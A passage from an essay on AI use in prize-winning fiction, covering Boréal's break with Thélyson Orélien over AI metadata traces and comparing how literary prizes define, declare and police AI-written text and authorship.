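Orélien stayed silent for almost three weeks. On 13 October he sent the press a statement, which Nolin prints in full. He said that he began the novel in Laval, near Montreal, in the autumn of 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. He said he then cut scenes, reworked passages and changed characters. He wrote that no sentence in the book came from a machine, and that the order and meaning of the story didn't either. He described threats and racist harassment, and argued that a mistake of his youth could not be used as proof against a novel begun in 2017.

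He admitted occasionally using "tools" for research, especially on foreign idioms. The Canadian Press took this to mean AI, which is the natural reading, though he did not use the word there.

No LLM available in 2019 could have written a 300-page French novel. If a copy of Orélien's 2019 draft survives with a date that someone else can confirm, such as in an email to a friend, then an LLM did not write any sentence that appears in both the draft and the published book. An investigator could count those sentences. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza did not have this advantage in the Caine review, since he wrote all his drafts in 2025, when LLMs could already write a story. The 2019 draft would not show whether an LLM wrote any of the pages that Orélien added or rewrote after 2022, but it would show how many such pages there were.

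Orélien never published such a comparison. Boréal confirmed in mid-October that he had given up compiling his evidence, according to CP24's *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026). The publisher said it respected his decision but would have preferred definite answers. The decision leaves his strongest argument without support, but it is not an admission. He had told a reporter in September that he wanted to look after his physical and mental health, and writers lose old files.

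### AI traces in the working files

Boréal reversed its position within a week. On 14 October it was still selling the novel and said it had nothing that established AI use with certainty. Le Nouvelliste's *L'éditeur québécois Boréal maintient son soutien à Thélyson Orélien* (2026) reports that Boréal said a publisher "n'a pas à exiger des preuves" (does not have to demand proof) from its authors, and that Orélien should not become a scapegoat for people's worries about AI.

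On 21 October, Boréal cut ties with Orélien. It had gathered all the working versions of the novel and ordered an outside analysis, which found "des traces de balises d'IA" (traces of AI tags) in the metadata of some documents. In *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*, Ndongo quotes the publisher's conclusion that AI had played a part in the writing process, although Orélien had assured it several times that he had never used AI to create the novel. Boréal said it would not reprint the book or publish anything else by him.

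In the same announcement, Boréal said that it did not know how far AI had contributed and would "likely never have a definitive answer". Some headlines were worded less carefully. *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (Fabris, 2026) attributes the claim to the publisher, but "used AI to write his novel" suggests more than a part in the process. *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (Legouge, 2026) gives a better account, describing a new kind of evidence, no longer a detector's score, that still did not establish what the AI had done.

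Boréal has described the traces only in those few words, and several things could fit them:

- A chatbot that produces a downloadable Word file may leave the name of the software that built the file in its properties. This would show that the document came out of an AI system, though the author might have put his own chapter in.
- Text copied from a chatbot's web page can carry hidden formatting code into the document. This would mark particular passages, and an analyst could then look for them in the printed book.
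- An AI add-on inside a word processor may record that it was active, perhaps only to correct spelling.

Ndongo explains the finding by noting that some AI models put invisible watermarks in their output. In text, such a watermark is normally a slight bias in word choice that only someone who knows the pattern can detect. It would be in the sentences, not in the file's metadata, so this explanation does not fit Boréal's description very well.

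Like Kundizeza's drafts, such traces come from the file's history, not its wording. An unusual style can't put a tag in a document, so if the detector results and the tags both point to AI, the case that AI was involved is considerably stronger than with either alone.

The tag does not show what the AI did. Orélien could have left it by pasting a chatbot's reply about a Spanish idiom into his manuscript, or by running a grammar check on a whole chapter, which he might sincerely not count as using AI to create the novel. Either would be consistent with his statement of 13 October. But the same tag could also come from a chatbot that had rewritten the 2019 draft from beginning to end or invented new chapters, in which case his denial would be false. The analysts found the traces among versions of the novel rather than in separate research notes, which makes the innocent explanations somewhat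 less likely but does not rule them out.

It also matters who left the traces and when, because the author, editors and proofreaders all handle a manuscript, and any of them might open it with an AI tool. A tag in a version from before Orélien sent the book to Boréal would point to him much more clearly than one in a late set of corrections. Boréal could answer these questions without publishing any of the manuscript by releasing the analyst's report, or a summary with the dates of the files, the type of tag and the amount of text affected.

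Boréal's finding deserves some trust even without those details, because it went against the publisher's immediate interest. The warehouse had sold out of the novel, and a new printing was due that week. By then, though, defending the novelist was also starting to hurt Boréal's reputation.

The finding supports only part of what the Académie said. If the analysis is right, AI had some role in making the novel, and the Académie's suspicion was not baseless. But Boréal's evidence does not show that the novel is "largely" a machine's work, and it came 26 days after the decision, so the Académie could not have relied on it.

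### After the break

Orélien gave the same answer as before. "Le livre a été écrit par moi" ("The book was written by me"), he said in RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026), published the day after Boréal's announcement.

The break concerned Boréal's own edition and its future dealings with him. The Canadian Press report of the announcement mentions no similar step by Grasset, which had defended him in September. It lists the Fnac prize among the novel's honours and does not mention a withdrawal. Fnac faces a harder decision than the Académie did, because withdrawing a prize, unlike removing a title from a longlist, means announcing that the winner didn't deserve it, and Boréal's evidence does not settle whether that is true.

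*Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (Pereira, 2026) reports that the novel had sold nearly 65,000 copies in France in six weeks by the end of September, and that sales peaked after the accusations. *Ce roman controversé exclu de la sélection du Goncourt* (Chauvin, 2026) reports that it reached the top of the French sales list, ahead of the popular novelist Marc Levy. In Quebec, however, Boréal said that sales had slowed since the controversy began. French readers may have bought the novel out of curiosity as much as indifference to AI, and those who bought it in September did so before anyone had examined its files.

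The Prix Pascal was the one new French prize that autumn with detailed terms on AI, and it requires entrants to use it. Archimag's *C'était ça ou écrire avec l'IA* (2026), whose headline borrows the novel's title, presented the prize as arriving a month after the Orélien row. The Académie's September statement, by contrast, gives a principle but doesn't ask publishers or authors for a declaration, define how much AI is too much or set out a procedure for future accusations. Novelists hoping for a place on the 2027 list can tell from it that machine-written books are unwelcome, but not whether they may use a chatbot for small tasks such as checking the meaning of a foreign idiom.

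## One manuscript under many rules: how the prizes differ and what each takes an author to be

The Académie Goncourt cited no rule on AI when it dropped Thélyson Orélien's novel. Other prizes of similar standing have such rules but have not yet had to apply them in a dispute as public as his. The Booker Prize Foundation's *The Bukhman International Booker Prize 2027 Rules & submissions* (2026), which govern the leading British award for translated fiction, require a human author and a human translator and exclude any book containing AI-written text. The Giller Prize's *2026 Submission Guidelines* exclude AI-generated text "in part or in whole" from Canada's C$100,000 fiction award. The Women's Prize for Fiction's *Terms and conditions of entry* (2025) require a single human author and exclude novels that are ghostwritten or contain AI text.

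### Asking the publisher, asking the entrant, or not asking

All three prizes take entries from publishers, as does the Booker Prize for novels written in English (Booker Prize Foundation, *Enter the Booker Prize*). The three prizes' rules don't explain how the organisers would find AI text. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller, says publishers work closely with their authors and can judge better than she can (The Canadian Press, *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position*, 2026). The Writers' Trust, another Canadian prize-giver, has a similar ban. The Canada Council is still writing a policy for the Governor General's Literary Awards and hopes to have it ready for the next round.

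A publisher does see drafts, but it mostly knows about AI use only what the author has disclosed, as Boréal found with Orélien. In a letter printed with Jane Friedman's *Writing & Publishing Awards Have Difficult Decisions to Make Regarding AI*, the non-fiction editor Molly Gage described working with nine authors over nine months. All had contracts that required them to disclose LLM use, but none did so at first. Five admitted it after an editor or reviewer asked them directly. The sample is small, and the questions followed signs of AI in the drafts, but these authors disclosed more when asked directly than when only their contracts required it.

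Some organisers ask entrants to disclose their use of AI. The Alberta Book Publishing Awards' *Eligibility, Conditions, and Attestation (2026)* (2025) requires publishers to disclose any use of generative AI when they enter a book. The Pulitzer Prizes have required disclosure since 2024 and will extend the requirement to books from 2027. Eight winners and finalists reported AI use in 2026, a record, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. The Minnesota Star Tribune, for instance, had ChatGPT translate a killer's diary written in mock Cyrillic and had language experts check the result. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2027 Pulitzer Prize Contest Open to Music Entries* (2026) also asks composers whether they used AI tools and what the tools contributed.

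The *Call for Entries* for the Independent Book Publishers Association (IBPA) 2026 awards does not mention AI. Luke Stoffel, who is dyslexic, won his silver medal in a category for neurodivergent communities, where judges first consider what a book contributes to the community. According to Friedman, he had worked on his memoir since 2016 with a writing group and a developmental editor, and at first he told ChatGPT only to fix the grammar and leave his voice alone. ChatGPT later helped him develop the story, and he reveals at the end of the book that he used it.

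Stoffel (2026), in *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist*, writes that three judges read the finished book, "disclosure and all", and gave it a medal. The association that awarded it sends judges' forms back to entrants word for word, so he may be able to show what they thought of the AI. He also says he stayed out of Foreword's contest because it barred AI-generated content.

### The rules side by side

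Few book awards are as open about using AI detectors as the Next Generation Indie Book Awards, an American contest for independent publishers and authors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* also sets out a range of penalties. The table compares this policy with the other new rules and with those from the disputes already described.

| Prize and year | What the rule bars | Who declares what | How organisers check | Sanction |
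|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Booker Prize, 2027 | AI-written text; AI translation | Publisher enters the book; no AI declaration in the rules | No method set out | Ineligibility; the chief executive's ruling is final |
| Women's Prize for Fiction, 2026 | AI-written text; ghostwriting | Publisher answers for eligibility | No method set out | Ineligibility |
| Giller Prize, 2026 | Any AI-generated text | Publisher signs the entry form | Relies on publishers | Ineligibility |
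| Next Generation Indie Book Awards, 2027 | Generated text, images and translations | Entrant credits AI used for ideas | AI detectors | Warning or disqualification; exclusion for repeat offenders |
| Nebula Awards, 2026 | LLM-written text; LLM use "at any point" in writing | Finalist discloses LLM use | Good-faith statements; a commissioner decides doubtful cases | Disqualification, with a right of appeal |
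| Caine Prize, 2027 | AI-generated and AI-translated stories | Publisher on entry; author on reaching the shortlist | Detector, if the writer consents | Ineligibility |
| Commonwealth Short Story Prize, 2026 | Work that is not the entrant's own | Entrant confirms originality; shortlisted writers also denied AI use | Interviews and drafts, after an accusation | None needed; rules under review |
| Prix Goncourt, 2026 | No written AI rule cited | No declaration cited | Outside analyses | Removal from the longlist |
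| Ockham awards, 2026 | AI-authored text; AI-generated illustrations, including covers | Publisher confirms that it understands the conditions | Followed up a bookseller's tip | Disqualification, later reversed |
| Indie Game Awards, 2025 | Any generative AI in development | Studio's representative | Acted on an old interview | Loss of both awards |
| World Press Photo, 2026 | Generated images, generative fill, AI enlargement | Photographer supplies original files | Two analysts compare the files | Disqualification |
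| Sony awards, Open competition, 2026 | Pictures that began as generated images | Photographer describes changes | May ask for the original file | Ineligibility |
| Grammys | Works without a meaningful human part in the category's craft | No declaration in the rule | No method set out | Ineligibility |
| Oscars, films of 2026 | Roles not performed by humans; screenplays not written by humans | Film-makers, if the academy asks | May request information | Ineligibility in the category |
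| BAFTA Games Awards, from late 2025 | No general ban; the final art must show human achievement | Entrant, if BAFTA asks | May request evidence | Loss of the award for false information |
| Pulitzer Prizes, music, 2027 | No ban in the announcement | Entrant explains any AI contribution | No method set out | None set out |
| Hoshi Shinichi Award, 2026 | No ban | Entrant follows separate instructions on AI | Counts the entries that used AI | Loss of the award for copyright infringement |
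| Prix Pascal, 2026 | Books written without AI | Entrant names the LLM and supplies the prompt or agents | Jury reads the technical file | None set out |
| IBPA awards, 2026 | No AI rule | No declaration | No check | None |

Exclusion is the usual penalty, whether AI wrote one sentence or the whole book. Some rules require very little proof. The Florida Book Awards' *Frequently Asked Questions* provide for disqualifying a book if "it is believed to be" AI-written, but don't specify who must believe this or on what evidence.

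### One story under nine rules

Suppose a Portuguese writer, Inês, asks a chatbot for ten plots and picks one about a care robot that learns to lie. She drafts the story in Portuguese, has a program translate it into English and revises the result. An LLM-based grammar checker suggests commas and a few rewordings, most of which she accepts. Four lines of the robot's speech, about 40 words out of 5,000, come unchanged from a chatbot. Her publisher releases the story as a small book with an AI-generated cover.

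The Bath Novel Awards' *Prize terms and submissions information* excludes anything "originated, written or edited" by AI. BookLife, a Publishers Weekly service for self-published authors, excludes AI-generated books from its prize. Its 2024 policy made an exception for AI material that is central to a book's premise, if readers can identify it.

The table ignores each prize's limits on length, genre and nationality. "Allowed" means that the rule doesn't exclude the story for that use.

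| Rule | Chatbot's plot | Machine translation | Grammar checker | Robot's four lines | Generated cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBPA | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Eligible |
| Hoshi | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not relevant | Eligible |
| BookLife | Probably allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed if central and clearly marked | Unclear | Possibly eligible |
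| Giller Prize | Allowed | Probably barred | Probably allowed | Barred | Allowed | Ineligible |
| International Booker | Allowed | Barred | Probably allowed | Barred | Allowed | Ineligible |
| Nebula | Unclear | Barred | Depends on the program | Barred | Allowed | Ineligible |
| Ockham, 2026 rule as first applied | Unclear | Probably barred | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Ineligible |
| Next Generation Indie | Allowed with credit | Barred | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Ineligible |
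| Bath Novel Awards | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred | Not relevant | Ineligible |

Six rules exclude the story, and the robot's 40 words alone are enough under each of them. Only Bath clearly bars the plot, although the plot shaped every page. A ban on text can therefore allow a larger contribution while excluding a smaller one.

If Inês wrote the four lines and translated the draft herself, she would probably qualify for the Giller and the International Booker. The cover would still exclude her from the Next Generation awards and, under the original rule, from the Ockhams. The Nebula decision would depend on whether looking for a plot is part of the "writing process" and on how her grammar checker works.

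BookLife's exception fits the robot's speech well, provided the novelist tells readers where it came from. The exception resembles one Akutagawa judge's reason for accepting Rie Kudan's chatbot dialogue. But a novel with even about a page of adapted ChatGPT text, which is Kudan's corrected figure, would be ineligible for the International Booker, however well the text suited the speaker.

The prizes also differ on translation. The Golden Crown Literary Society's *Awards Changes* admits AI-assisted books to the Goldie awards but counts a book that AI translated into English as AI-generated. The Pulitzer book prizes would reject the story even if a person had translated it, because the Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements* excludes any text first written in another language.

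The International Booker has a financial reason to exclude machine-translated books. It accepts authors who translate their own work, and it pays £50,000 for the writing and £50,000 for the translation. If it allowed machine translation, Inês could collect the second £50,000 for a program's work.

The rules on grammar checkers are less consistent. The Next Generation policy lets AI check "grammar and style", but its definition of AI-generated content includes text that AI has "modified", so a reworded sentence that Inês accepted seems both permitted and forbidden. Realm Makers' *Generative AI Policy for The Realm Awards and The Aurora Contest*, which covers fantasy and science fiction, handles this better by applying its rules to individual features rather than whole products, so ordinary software may be allowed even if a feature in it that generates sentences is not.

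Realm Makers also has a sensible rule on covers. An AI-generated cover cannot win the cover design award, but the book can still compete for its text. Under this rule, Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither would not have been disqualified in New Zealand. The City of Montréal's *Grand Prix du livre de Montréal*, by contrast, excludes books whose "texts and/or illustrations" were made even partly with generative AI. It is unclear whether a cover counts as an illustration.

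Inês would probably be eligible under a test of human contribution. The Australian Business Book Awards' *AI Usage Policy* excludes books that AI has substantially generated "without significant human authorship", and she wrote nearly all of hers in Portuguese. Entrants needn't report routine help unless the organisers ask, so she would also have to judge whether machine translation counts as routine.

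No one could fill in a complete declaration for this book without asking somebody else. Inês knows about the plot, the translation, the checker and the robot, but perhaps only her publisher knows how the designer made the cover.

### Four ideas of an author

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman separated three roles that people usually lump together as "the speaker". The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the person whose position they express. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a colleague wrote for a minister, each of them fills a different role. Much of the disagreement between prizes is about which role to honour.

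The bans on AI text treat the author as the person who writes the sentences, which matches what most readers assume about a novel. The Women's Prize applies this idea consistently, since it excludes ghostwriters too. It also excludes books with "editorial mentors", but doesn't specify how much mentoring is too much. The Giller and International Booker rules don't mention ghostwriters, so as written they would exclude Inês for 40 words of robot speech but not a novel that a hired writer produced for someone else.

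Translation is a harder test of this idea, because a reader of a translated novel reads the translator's sentences throughout, which would make the translator the sole author of the English book. Prize organisers don't accept that. The International Booker splits its money equally between author and translator, while the Giller gives 70 per cent to the author and 30 per cent to the translator. For the children's prize, the Booker Prize Foundation (2026) shares the money for an illustrated book between writer and illustrator, either equally or 75 to 25. These organisers evidently think inventing a story matters a good deal, even when somebody else supplies the final words or the pictures.

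Some prizes take the author to be the person who chooses and directs. In a 1967 essay, the artist Sol LeWitt wrote that in conceptual art the planning comes first and "the execution is a perfunctory affair". Assistants drew many of his wall drawings from his instructions, and museums credit the drawings to him. The Prix Pascal applies much the same idea to novels. The Lumen Prize, an award for art made with technology, went further in 2025 when it honoured Sasha Stiles for a system that writes a new poem each time a visitor refreshes it. Yu notes that the award was for the system, not any one poem.

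The legal scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo set a stricter condition in their 2019 article *Authors and Machines*, arguing that an author must both conceive the work and control how it is carried out. A studio assistant who follows a detailed plan acts for the artist, but someone who receives a vague request and makes most of the decisions does not. A ghostwriter's client who supplies a life story and approves the chapters might pass LeWitt's test but fail theirs.

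Stoffel's account fits this second idea. He says that he brought the ideas and the argument, and that when the machine produced junk, he made it change the words back. But choosing a text doesn't by itself make someone its author, since a prize jury picks one out of hundreds and nobody says the jurors wrote it. An editor who commissions a novel, rejects two drafts and asks for a new ending has done more than choose, but still doesn't usually claim to have written it. Direction counts for more the closer it comes to particular scenes and sentences, and Inês's choice of one plot out of ten is not very close to them.

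Some prize rules treat the author as the person who is responsible for the work. Michel Foucault argued in his 1969 lecture *What Is an Author?* that texts began to have authors when somebody could be punished for them. The Hoshi award's rule that a non-human entrant must name a guardian follows a similar logic, since an organiser can't hold a program responsible. Responsibility matters most in non-fiction, where readers need somebody to answer for the facts. The Australian business awards make authors fully responsible for their books' accuracy, however the books were written.

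If an author is whoever accepts responsibility for a work, a politician is the author of a ghostwritten memoir, which is roughly how the public treats such books. This standard does not work for awarding a literary prize, because people can accept responsibility for work they did not do. Publishers also answer for what they publish, and translators answer for the accuracy of a translation but not for the plot.

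**The person who discloses honestly.** Stoffel thinks that once detectors fail, "an author telling you the truth is the only signal left". Honesty is a good reason to trust someone's account of how they made a book, but it doesn't make them its author. Someone who truthfully reports that a chatbot wrote every word of a novel has still not written it. Disclosure helps jurors apply one of the other ideas of what an author is.

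It also raises a question of fairness, because prize organizers ask entrants about chatbots but seldom about help from other people. Don Jones, one of Friedman's readers, asks whether writers should also have to disclose that an award-winning spouse regularly edits their work, or that they could afford a very expensive editor. Translators are usually credited in the book, ghostwriters often sign away their right to credit, and authors may thank their editors in the acknowledgements.

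Another reader compared AI to performance-enhancing drugs in the Olympics. Friedman answered that ghostwriters, research assistants and spellcheckers have always improved writers' output, and that one writer's use of AI doesn't obviously cheat another. She is right about unequal help, since book prizes have never tried to equalise conditions as sports do. But a prize has a limited number of winners, so help that improves one book's chances reduces those of others.

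The comparison with drugs is more convincing for contests such as the Commonwealth and Caine prizes, which exist partly to find writers and start their careers. Their organisers are counting on what the winners will write next. Friedman's advice to judge "output, not process" suits the IBPA awards much better, because they are for publishers and their declared purpose is to recognise excellence in "book editorial and design".

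She expects anti-AI policies to disappear in the long run, because detectors may not keep up and nobody can say what percentage of AI text is acceptable. Stoffel's article illustrates the second problem. He ran it through Pangram, which rated it 82 per cent AI-generated, although he says the AI had only fixed the punctuation and argued with him about structure. "So now an editor counts as a ghostwriter?" he asks. Most people would say no if that was all the AI did. But the score gives some reason to suspect that the AI also changed much of the wording, and an editor who rewrote most of the sentences would be close to a ghostwriter.

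### Credit for the writers behind the model

Under all four ideas, the author is someone who worked on the text. Some writers also object to books they never saw, because companies trained the LLM used for those books on the writers' own work. Dancey-Downs describes a protest paperback, *Don't Steal This Book*, with 88 pages of authors' names followed by 86 blank pages. The blank pages represent what the campaigners think will remain if the British government legalises such training.

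Some artists have used systems whose sources they could name. Lillian-Yvonne Bertram won a 2023 American chapbook contest with *A Black Story May Contain Sensitive Content*, partly written with a model trained on the work of the poet Gwendolyn Brooks. Karen Ann Donnachie and Andy Simionato won the 2020 Coover Award with a machine that finds short poems in printed books by erasing the surrounding words, so every poem has an identifiable source. With a general chatbot, nobody can say whose novels shaped Inês's robot.

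A common reply is that human writers also learn from books without crediting them all. The comparison has some merit, since Inês could not list everyone who taught her to write dialogue. But she presumably bought or borrowed those books, and no reader absorbs a whole library at once to sell the resulting skill to millions of customers.

A second reply is that payment has begun. Friedman points to licensing deals and to a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A British novelist commented under the article that Anthropic had scraped four of her novels but that a cut-off date excluded her from the settlement. She added that many other British writers were ineligible because their publishers had not registered their books in the United States. Friedman conceded the point about her case and said more than 100 other lawsuits were still in progress.

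Calling these writers co-authors of Inês's story would stretch the word too far. They did not choose its words, direct its writing or agree to answer for it. They can have a good claim to be asked for consent and to be paid without being authors of everything the model produces, just as a photographer whose camera is stolen can object to the theft without being the author of the pictures the thief takes with it.

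A prize can't settle that claim, since disqualifying Inês would not compensate anyone. An organiser may still reasonably refuse to honour work made with tools that its own members regard as stolen goods. A less drastic step would be to ask entrants which model they used, as the Prix Pascal does, and treat models trained with permission differently.

### What a "Human Authored" mark certifies

Some writers want to prove that their work is human before anyone asks. The Authors Guild began offering its members a "Human Authored" logo in January 2025. The Guild says it issued a new version in March 2026 and opened the scheme to anyone with a book published in the United States, and later to publishers buying in bulk. The Society of Authors runs the British counterpart.

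According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an author who isn't a member pays $10 per title and proves their identity through an outside company. The author then signs a licence agreement promising that humans wrote the text, apart from a "very small or trifling" amount. The Guild issues a registration number that anyone can look up in a public database. It doesn't read the book or run it through a detector, because it knows of no test it considers truly reliable.

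The Guild verifies who made the promise, but not whether it is true. Friedman concludes that the mark "doesn't solve anything". The Guild replies that publishing already depends on signed promises of originality that publishers don't independently check, and that nobody calls those contracts a mere honour system. A false promise breaches the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark and may defraud consumers, so the author could have to pay damages. The Guild also limits how many new titles a person can register in a year, which should discourage people who generate books in bulk.

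That gives the mark more force than an unsigned statement and about as much as a prize declaration with real penalties. It would be weak evidence in a case like Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza's, where everybody knew who had made the promise and the dispute was about whether to believe it.

The Guild's definition is looser than most of the bans. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) reports that the "minimal, trivial uses" permitted at launch included spelling checks, brainstorming and research. Inês could therefore keep her plot and her grammar checker, and the cover would not matter because the mark applies to the text. Her translation would need its own certificate, which a machine translation would be very unlikely to get.

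The robot's four lines are a borderline case. They make up less than 1 per cent of the story, but elsewhere the FAQ treats it as a breach to use the mark on a book with "some or all" of its text generated by AI.

For heavier editing, the Guild suggests asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim co-authorship. This gives a workable answer to Stoffel's question about editors and ghostwriters, because it judges a machine's help by the standard long applied to human help. Under this test, Stoffel would be the sole author if ChatGPT had only corrected his grammar, but he would have to consult a lawyer if it had done much more.

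Other services try to check the writing itself. Verify My Writing uses the AI detector Pangram, so its certificates can be no more reliable than Pangram. Some schemes require writers to install special software, which Friedman doubts will be widely adopted. She expects writers to pay for any certificate that a prize demands.
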